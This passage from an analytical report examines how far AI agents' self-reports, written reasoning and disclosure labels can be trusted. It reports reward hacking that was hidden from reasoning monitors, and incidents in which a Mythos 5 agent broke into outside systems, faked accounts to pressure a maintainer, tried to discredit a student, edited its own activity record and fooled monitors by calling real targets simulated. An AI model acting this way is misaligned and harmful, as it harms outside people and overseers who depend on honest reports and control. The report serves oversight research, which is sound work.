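The engineer could avoid most of this by suspending the agent's access, copying the logs and the conversation, and checking the backups before questioning the agent. It also matters that the copying comes before any repair, because Replit's documentation warned that a rollback discards the conversation with the AI. An investigator who restored the database first could lose the record of what the user had asked the agent to do.

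### Shortcuts missing from written reasoning

Written reasoning looks like a good compromise between a bare log and a later explanation, because it gives reasons and the model produces it before acting. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a good training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected a model's written reasoning during training at Google. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). By the end of the run, features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking had become 26% more common, but words associated with reward hacking appeared 61% less often, so anyone who monitored only those words would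 have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning so that the penalty could not reach it. Mentions of hacking then stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to fall in the first run. The result is limited because this was a small training run and not part of any model that Google released. Written reasoning also kept much of its value, since even at the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. A mention of a shortcut was therefore a useful warning, but the absence of one was poor evidence that the model had done the work honestly.

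Avoiding Google's mistake may not be enough to prevent the problem. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained openly available models and, in some runs, penalised them for drifting too far from their original behaviour, a common technique that doesn't single out mentions of hacking. The models in those runs learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described solving the task properly.

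Some of a model's processing may never appear in its written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If so, even an accurate transcript would be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer.

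Researchers at Anthropic use written reasoning when they investigate misbehaving models, but they treat it cautiously. They also consider what else the model could have done, and they vary details of the scenario to see whether the behaviour changes. If the reasoning attributes the behaviour to an ambiguous instruction, for example, the researchers can clarify the instruction and rerun the scenario. If the model still does the same thing, the ambiguity probably wasn't the main cause. Few companies could do this after every incident, but it tests an explanation much better than asking the model whether it is sure.

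### Confident wording and guessing

A reviewer who has no time to rerun anything may have to judge an account by how it reads. Dykstra warns that a well-written explanation can lead a reviewer to overlook missing evidence, and that a concise summary of an incident can hide uncertainty. Both effects are plausible, but Dykstra doesn't measure them. Researchers could give reviewers the same false account of an incident in short and long versions, some hesitant and some confident, and compare how many reviewers of each version open the log.

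There is better evidence that models often give an answer when they don't have a correct one. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 factual questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions where a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of those it doesn't answer correctly.

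Guessing rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed 4% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, compared with 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

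These percentages cover only the questions each model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42% and amounts to about five wrong answers per 100 questions. More accurate models don't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of the models tested, yet it guessed at most of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Argon guessed least but answered only 48% correctly.

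The test has no questions about models' own actions, so its figures don't measure the chance that a confession is false. An agent may also have access to the relevant logs, while the models in the test had to rely on what they had learned in training. The results are relevant to one part of the Replit case, because whether a product can restore a deleted database is an ordinary factual question, and a model that doesn't know the answer may guess. The user sees a confident sentence and can't easily tell that it was a guess.

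A chatbot's expressions of doubt are more useful than its expressions of confidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research that found chatbots can't always judge their own confidence accurately. It still recommends asking them how confident they are, because low confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted.

### When a self-report is a useful lead

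People who use agents to repair software could fairly object that self-reports often save time. An agent can search thousands of lines of logs faster than a person and point to the one that matters. Even the Replit agent's confession was useful in this way, because the agent named the instruction it had broken and the file that contained it, and Lemkin could check both.

A self-report is most useful as a lead when four conditions hold:

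- It names something specific. An investigator can compare "I ran a delete command at 4:12" with the log. "I lost track of what mattered" gives the investigator nothing to look up.
- Independent records exist. They need to come from software that the agent can't alter, which the operator has to arrange before anything goes wrong, and someone should copy them before questioning the agent.
- The question doesn't contain the answer. "Which commands changed the database since Friday?" is better than "Why did you delete it?"
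- A false lead would cost little. Opening the wrong file wastes a minute, but abandoning a backup because the agent's output described it as destroyed could make a temporary loss permanent.

Asking the same question in several fresh sessions can also help. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) explains that a model may give slightly different answers about its own capabilities each time it gets the same prompt. If the answers conflict on whether a rollback is possible, at least one is wrong, and the investigator knows to test it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every session runs on the same model and may repeat the same mistake.

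## Who gains when people misjudge whether an agent acted on its own?

When an AI agent does something surprising, promoters and companies can profit if people believe it acted on its own, even though a person directed the act or performed it. People can also make the opposite mistake and attribute something the agent did by itself to a person or a harmless game, which can leave defenders unprepared.

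### Moltbook's million agents

In late January 2026, Moltbook opened as a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only. Its agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at set intervals and lets it read, post and comment. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered in the first three days. In posts that went viral, agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

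The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. According to the database, about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped a person from registering more with a script. The database also exposed the agents' API keys, the passwords software uses to log in. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. A post under an agent's name could therefore have come from the agent, its operator or a stranger.

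One person can set up 88 agents and leave them all running, so the 88-to-1 ratio isn't evidence that people wrote the posts. The membership figure still meant little, both because of that ratio and because Li found only about 56,000 accounts that had posted or commented in the first two weeks, although that count misses some accounts that only commented.

Operators who saw Moltbook as a place for agents to socialise also risked their own data. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments, and found that agents had published API keys, passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. Their software identified these by format, so some may have been fake. Li cites another analysis that found prompt injections in 2.6% of the site's content. An agent that reads strangers' posts and has access to its operator's passwords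 is an easy target, whether or not anyone thinks it is conscious.

### Detecting a person behind the posts

Li tried to identify human prompting from the timing of posts. Moltbook's standard instructions had agents check the site at least four hours apart. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person who keeps telling it to post will make the gaps uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.5.

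Li counted values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. By that standard, 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. These percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, about 18% of the accounts Li found.

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral topics. Irregular accounts were the first to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion. The first anti-human post came from an account in the unclear range, and Li could not classify the first accounts for the other two topics by their timing. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

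That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Only 15.3% of the classified accounts were regular, so if four of them had been picked at random to start four topics, there would be about a 51% chance that none was regular.

Timing also can't show who chose the words. If an operator tells an agent once to promote a token and then lets it post every four hours, Li's method would classify the posts as autonomous. The method can also fail to identify autonomous posting. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions, without anyone prompting it, would score about 0.7, which is in the unclear range.

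After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, which could distort the scores even more. If an agent normally posts every four hours but one of 20 gaps between its posts lasts 44 hours, its score rises to about 1.5. Unless the calculation excludes the outage, it will mislabel agents that otherwise post regularly as "human-influenced."

Li treats the outage as the main check on the method. Moltbook reset every agent's login, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that people were directing the irregular accounts. But every agent needed a person to log it back in, so an agent may have returned early only because its operator was paying attention. Elsewhere, Li attributes a rise in regular accounts to agents that "required no manual reconfiguration", which contradicts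 the reset. The paper also gives two dates for the start of the outage, 31 January and 1 February, and lists 101 comments from 2 February, when the site was offline according to both versions.

Several topics became rarer after the outage, which Li reads as a sign that they had depended on people. Anti-human content, for example, fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But a topic can also become rarer because interest in it fades. Use of the phrase "my human" also fell almost fourfold, although Li traces it to Moltbook's instructions to agents and not to prompting by operators. The same instructions suggested starting a discussion about "AI/agent life", which may account for some of the posts about consciousness.

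Other evidence of human involvement is more direct. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Brach and colleagues cite research that found activity peaked during North American and European business hours. This suggests that people often triggered the posts, although some agents may have run on computers their owners switched off at night.

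Nobody has shown how much of the content on Moltbook humans wrote. But even if AI agents wrote every post on their own, the screenshots were no better evidence of machine consciousness than Blake Lemoine's LaMDA transcript.

### Who made money from Moltbook?

Li reports that a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on attention, rose 1,800% on the idea that the machines were sentient. Anyone who already held it could have sold at a large profit to people who believed the story. Li doesn't identify the sellers or connect them to the viral posts, so the price rise shows a financial motive for staging machine consciousness, but not that anyone acted on it.

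Promotion was common on the site. Brach and colleagues found that minting and trading tokens were among the most prominent topics, and that spam and self-advertising drove much of the commenting in financial communities. According to Li, promotional content rose from 20.1% of posts before the outage to 28.0% after, perhaps because operators with something to sell were the most eager to log back in.

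Someone also seems to have used four accounts to fake a crowd of commenters. The accounts produced 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February, and often commented on the same post within seconds of each other. These comments made up about 3% of the 3.86 million posted over the two weeks. Li describes them as 32% of all comments, but that figure counts only the comments collected up to then. The timing suggests a single operator, although the comments were more varied than usual, which Li acknowledges is evidence against that. A reader who took the accounts for four independent agents would have overestimated how much interest a post had attracted.

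### An "AI" that was allegedly a call centre

People can also overstate a system's autonomy by hiding the workers who do its job. In April 2025, US prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud. Nate offered to complete purchases on almost any shopping site with one tap. Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors AI did this without human intervention, except in unusual cases. They allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand.

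If the indictment's allegations are true, investors put more than $40 million into a company whose costs would rise with every order, because each order needed a worker. Software that worked alone could have handled a million more orders at little extra cost, and that prospect made the company look valuable. Customers may also have thought that only software was handling their orders, when a stranger could see what they were buying and where they lived.

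Nate allegedly passed off human work as automation, the reverse of a chatbot posing as a human. People could be misled by this without believing that Nate had a mind. A fluent conversation would not have revealed the deception, but an investor could have asked to see orders go through while the contractors were offline, or compared the number of orders with the payroll. Prosecutors allege that Saniger kept the real automation figures from investors and most employees.

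### An airline that blamed its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. Its reply indicated that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, so the airline refused to pay the difference.

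Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". That was Rivers's interpretation, and the airline may not have put its case so starkly. The argument would have been surprising even about a human employee, since employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers.

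Rivers found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. A company could still save money if its customers believe the argument, because most people wouldn't go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, especially if they had accepted that the software made the decision and nobody at the company was to blame.

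The chatbot gave its advice shortly before ChatGPT's release, so a company evidently doesn't need a highly autonomous system to try this defence, though the defence will sound more convincing as systems do more on their own.

### Autonomous acts that people explain away

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. OpenAI had disclosed its own incident nine days earlier. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, one analyst joked that Anthropic was trying to look cooler than OpenAI, and another, Kolsky, said it was unclear whether the models were really escaping on their own. The article also notes that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting.

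Testers did prompt the models, but that doesn't show that a person was in control. They asked each model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They also told the models that there was no internet access, although a configuration mistake had left it open. No person chose the steps that one model, Mythos 5, then took. It spent much of its run trying to open accounts so that it could publish a malicious package on a public software site. Anthropic reports that 15 outside systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that test new software in isolation. One of those systems leaked a password, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

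AI companies can benefit when their models look powerful, so it is reasonable to suspect their motives. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models and has no product to sell, reported a similar incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise on seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

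In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created fake accounts to press one of them to approve the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent then used another fake account to try to discredit Demir. It also edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

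AISI had never instructed the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to complete within its intended limits, which may have encouraged extreme methods. But agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

The maintainer didn't need to know that one agent was behind several accounts, because reading the code was enough. Knowing this mattered a great deal to the people trying to stop the attack. If they had assumed a human criminal was running the accounts, they might have looked for someone with a grudge while the agent kept working. AISI contained the incident by shutting down every run within about an hour of discovering it.

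The agent's autonomy didn't shift responsibility from AISI to the agent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters, and given no instruction against deceiving people. AISI acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. An operator can be responsible for steps it didn't choose, so Air Canada's argument would be no better if its chatbot had been as autonomous as Mythos 5. That responsibility is one reason to tie every agent to a named operator.

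### Was the model only playing a part?

People could also dismiss these incidents as role-play. Security exercises are usually fictional, and Mythos 5 repeatedly described its targets as simulated in its written reasoning. Perhaps the model was acting out a hacking game and would have stopped if it had known real people were involved.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it revised that judgement and admitted that it had relied "solely on what Claude said it believed".

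The revision rests partly on tests of Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real after about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the malicious package, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays either way.

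If the model had gone ahead only because it thought the internet was simulated, that share should have fallen. But the role-play explanation is partly right. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch in AISI's incident. The researchers replayed the incident with up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every replay that contained all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO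 NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The exception was Opus 5.5, but the researchers think it may have done better partly because it recognised that it was being tested. The replays took place in a simulation, and the warnings appeared in a summary of the agent's earlier work, not in the user's instructions, where people would normally put them. The results are therefore better evidence that an agent's actions can contradict its answers than of how often an agent would attack someone in ordinary use.

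Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the environment as simulated. This is sensible, because Mythos 5's reasoning also described real systems as simulated.

Monitoring software can make this mistake too. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on records of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

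AISI found no clear sign of similar activity by agents outside testing, and Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Does it help to treat an agent as having a goal?

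Defenders can use Dennett's intentional stance to anticipate an agent's moves, by asking what would help it complete its task. In AISI's exercise, the agent had a difficult objective and an open internet connection. It could pursue the objective by getting code into a public project, but it would need a maintainer's approval, which fake supporters might help it get. A defender who assumed that agents lie only when told to would have had no reason to consider that the agent might invent supporters.

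AISI similarly explains the deception as a by-product of an agent persistently pursuing its task. It now recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit. But AISI acknowledges that it did not anticipate the behaviour, and after the event it is easy to make almost any behaviour look like a sensible step towards a goal. A fairer test would be to have defenders list an agent's likely moves before a run, with half of them reasoning from its goal and half from its past behaviour. Evaluators could then compare how accurate the lists were.

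The main objection is that people usually infer more than a goal. If they are told that an agent "lied", they may infer that it is malicious, and if they are told that it "got out", they may infer that it wants to be free. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of goals beyond the assigned task. AISI's agent didn't try to break out of its test environment and didn't need to, because AISI had given it internet access. A security team that expected an escape would have guarded against a breakout while the agent used the connection it already had.

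The Record reports that a smaller model, which summarises Mythos 5's reasoning, at one point refused to continue because it would not help with plans involving social engineering. AISI thought this supported the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal is fair evidence that the reasoning contained a plan to deceive people, but it can't show why Mythos 5 produced the plan. AISI also says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

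A charitable view of an agent's motives can be just as misleading. Someone who thinks an agent is well-meaning will expect it to stop once it recognises that its target is real, but in many of the replays it didn't stop. They will also expect it to remember a rule it has just followed. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier.

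Knowing the agent's goal would not have helped anyone predict that drop. A defender also has to know how the system handles its input, an approach Dennett called the design stance. A defender who knew this would repeat the limits just before any risky step or enforce them with software the agent can't override.

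## Does telling people that they are dealing with an AI protect them?

A common legal response to human-like AI is to require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. This works well to stop people from believing the chatbot is human, but it does much less to reduce misplaced trust in a system they already know is a machine.

### Which of the four beliefs disclosure can correct

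Disclosure would help a job seeker who chats with a recruiter for a week without learning that software wrote every reply. A clear notice at the start would let them decide whether to continue, what to reveal and whether to ask for a human.

Telling people that a system is an AI does far less to protect those who believe it cares about them, because most of them already know it is software. Babel and colleagues want most human-like systems to be open about being machines, with reminders such as "I am just a robot". But they acknowledge that people behave more positively towards a human-like system even when it is open about being a machine.

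Telling people that they are dealing with an AI also does little to prevent misplaced trust in its competence or honesty. For example, an accountant might know that an agent is an AI and still approve a forged invoice because the agent's summary describes it as verified. A label would not help, because it contains no information about whether the summary is accurate or whose instructions the agent followed.

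Labeling a system as AI could strengthen the belief that it acted without human direction. If a shop marks a refused refund "decided by AI", the customer has one more reason to blame the software rather than the manager who wrote the rule. The label would have to name the person or company responsible for the agent to correct this belief.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems to tell people when they are interacting directly with one. A provider is the company or other body that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the provider must give people this information clearly and no later than their first interaction.

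Deployers, the Act's term for those who use AI systems in their work, must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. It did not delay the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

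A provider or deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities do most of the enforcement.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) fill in many of the details that the Act leaves open, though they don't bind the courts. A notice only in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the system an "assistant" or stating that "Services on this website use AI". One prominent notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as companion apps, financial advice and conversations with children.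 Providers must also design their systems to disclose that they are AI whenever someone asks. The models that Gressel and colleagues instructed to keep up a human persona never did this.

Under the guidelines, an agent that makes a booking or negotiates a contract should disclose that it is an AI and also whom it is acting for. This could help people who would otherwise assume that nobody directed the agent. But Article 50 itself mentions only informing people that they are interacting with an AI, so a court could decide that naming the person behind the agent is optional.

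If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the Commission wants the provider to design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever such interaction is reasonably likely. Instructions may not be enough for an agent like Mythos 5, which created fake accounts although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The guidelines also mention digital credentials that would let others verify an agent's identity. These would be harder to evade, but only on websites that require them. An agent could still open an ordinary account elsewhere.

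The rules have two gaps that matter for security. The first is that providers don't have to disclose an AI when it is obviously an AI, which the Commission limits to cases with "almost no doubt left". Its examples include coding assistants for professional developers and internal assistants for properly trained staff. Many of the office agents that an attacker might corrupt therefore need no notice. This is reasonable, since the staff already know they are using an AI, but it means the law does little to protect them.

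The duty also covers only direct interaction with an AI. If customer service staff use AI to help write messages that they review and send themselves, the company doesn't have to tell the customer that AI was involved. Romance-scam workers who paste in replies from ChatGPT are doing much the same thing, so their victims might get no notice even if the scammers obeyed this part of the law.

### What California and China require

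A California law passed in 2018 prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on the state's general rules against unfair competition.

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in the state must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. The law excludes chatbots that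 companies use only for customer service.

Children get more protection. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an operator who knows that a user is a minor must disclose in every case that the chatbot is an AI. By default, the operator must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest taking a break. If the clock restarts with each session, a teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night would never see this reminder.

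According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft would have required a notice for every user at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. The final law requires no notice for adults who could not reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human, though a company can still exploit their attachment to it.

Users who can show an injury can sue an operator that breaks the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists the remedies as court orders, lawyers' fees and damages of at least $1,000. But someone who discovered the truth before losing anything might have no case. In the EU, the authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone affected can complain to them.

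China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required providers to tell users prominently that they were interacting with an AI, and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Unlike California's three-hour reminder, this one also applied to adults.

### What experiments on AI labels have found

According to the Commission, the notice should help people adjust their trust and avoid relying too much on AI. Both aims depend on people behaving differently once they learn they are dealing with an AI.

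*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

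The labels had a large effect on who people thought had written the message. Without a label, 31% thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. With the AI label, 94.6% thought an AI had written it.

The AI label's measured effect on persuasion was close to zero. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and support after reading differed by only 0.11 points between people who saw the label and people who didn't (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could have removed up to about a fifth of the messages' effect, but probably not more. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

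Among people who believed the label they saw, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.82 points compared with the human label, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). The difference was clearer among older participants, at 3.13 points. This is relevant because older people lose so much to romance fraud, but it is a single result from tests of five personal characteristics, and it compares the AI label with a human expert's name. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the comparison with no label is a better guide to a labelling law, because human messages would normally carry no label.

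These results don't prove that the label failed to protect people, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages and participants had no strong reason to resist them after learning the source. In the EU, an organisation that properly fact-checked such messages before publishing them and took editorial responsibility for them wouldn't have to label them. A better test of protection would use messages with serious errors and measure whether the label led people to check them. The word "expert" in the AI label may also have made it more impressive than an ordinary notice.

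Other experiments have found that labels affect people's opinion of the source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such research, describes one in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI. But they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use or share it. In another, people judged arguments labeled as coming from an AI to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as coming from a human, especially if the supposed human was an expert.

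The second finding seems to contradict Gallegos and colleagues, but the experiments may have measured different things. People can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues measured support directly because, in earlier research they cite, ratings of political messages didn't necessarily match the messages' effect on opinion. Labels apparently change people's beliefs about the source most reliably. They sometimes change people's opinions of the source, and are least likely to change what people do with the content.

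More specific labels don't necessarily work better. For example, the "Sponsored" label in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues' video on how language models generate text worked somewhat better, but few companies would show users a five-minute lesson before a chat.

None of these experiments tests disclosure in a long conversation with someone who seems human, where it should matter most. Researchers could repeat Gressel and colleagues' seven-day trial, tell half the participants at the start which partner is an AI, and compare how many in each half install the app it recommends. They could also tell some participants only on the sixth day, to see whether disclosure still works once people have become attached.

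### Criminals will not comply

A fraudster running a romance scam is already breaking the law against theft and won't disclose that the victim's girlfriend is an AI. The EU's rules make this worse in one respect, because Article 50 applies to AI systems and doesn't explicitly cover the general-purpose models underneath them. A fraudster who connects a model to a messaging app and runs the result would probably count as the provider who must disclose. The Commission only encourages the company that made the model to build disclosure into it.

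For this reason, disclosure laws are unlikely to stop romance scams. But companion-app companies, shops and recruitment companies also profit from confusion about AI, and a fine or a lawsuit can change what they do because they have offices, bank accounts and customers they want to keep. The EU rules also apply to some of the fraudsters' suppliers. A company that sells a ready-made talking avatar in the EU has to build in the disclosure, whoever its customers are.

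Honest companies may also need a law that requires disclosure. If people think less of an adviser once they know it is an AI, a company that discloses voluntarily could lose business to one that doesn't. Requiring every company to disclose removes that advantage.

Disclosure laws also give enforcers a violation that is easy to prove. To convict someone of fraud, prosecutors have to show that the person knowingly deceived others, as they must in the case against Nate's founder. To find a missing notice, an inspector can start a conversation with the chatbot and ask whether it is human. The authorities can then act before anyone has lost money. This is most useful against careless companies and those at the edge of the law, and much less so against an anonymous gang abroad, even though the AI Act formally covers foreign providers whose systems people use in the EU.

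### Labels may become background noise

People who see the same notice every day may stop reading it. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and advises companies to adapt their notices to the situation. Few participants in the experiment with corrupted agents confirmed that they had seen the notice at the start, which gives some reason to worry.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the notice. A warning about errors has to work every time, because any output could contain an error, but a notice that a helpdesk is automated has to work only once for each customer. A customer who has understood it loses nothing by ignoring it later, unless the other party changes, for example when an AI takes over a conversation from a human. A company could announce such changes and otherwise not repeat a notice that was already clear.

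Telling people that they are dealing with an AI when they ask should also work better than a banner, because they are paying attention when the answer arrives. But this helps only people who think to ask, and most participants in the seven-day trial had no reason to.

Reminders in companion apps are harder to defend on these grounds, because most users already know they are talking to software. A reminder might still help by interrupting a long session, but the benefit may then come from the pause rather than the information. Researchers could test this by comparing reminders that mention AI with reminders that only suggest a break.

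### A label may reassure people

Labeling a system as an AI could also make people trust it more, as the warnings about corrupted agents may have done. People may also think of machines as more objective than humans. One of Babel and colleagues' examples of transparent design is "Remember, I am just a robot but my calculations recommend...". Although "just a robot" is modest, the mention of calculations could make the advice seem more authoritative than a friend's opinion.

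Gallegos and colleagues looked for this effect and found no sign of it. People who saw the AI label were no more persuaded than people who saw no label, and they did not consider the message significantly more accurate. This is fairly good evidence that a label doesn't reassure people about a short political text. It is weaker evidence about an agent with access to someone's bank account, where "our certified AI assistant" might sound like a guarantee.

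The Commission says that a company that meets its transparency duties may still be using AI unlawfully. Customers are unlikely to know this, and could take an official label as a sign of approval. A company might also cite the label in its defence, arguing that customers knew they were dealing with an AI and should have checked its advice. That defence looks doubtful after *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, but it could still discourage people from complaining.

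Labels could do the most harm where they are missing, because if every honest company labels its chatbots, people may start to assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a human. That would help fraudsters who leave the label off. The participants in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment saw only one message each, so they had no chance to develop this habit. To test for it, researchers could show people a series of messages in which most of the AI-written ones are labelled, then show them an unlabelled one from an AI. If more people took it for human than in a group that had seen no labels, governments that require disclosure would also need to warn the public that a missing label does not prove a human wrote the message.

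## What should an interface show, and when should it interrupt?

People who know that an agent is software still have to decide whether to accept its work, and an AI label does little to help them. Designers can change what people see when they decide and how often the software prompts them for a decision. People can't judge an action from a vague description, and they stop reading if the software prompts them about everything.

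### OWASP's "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation"

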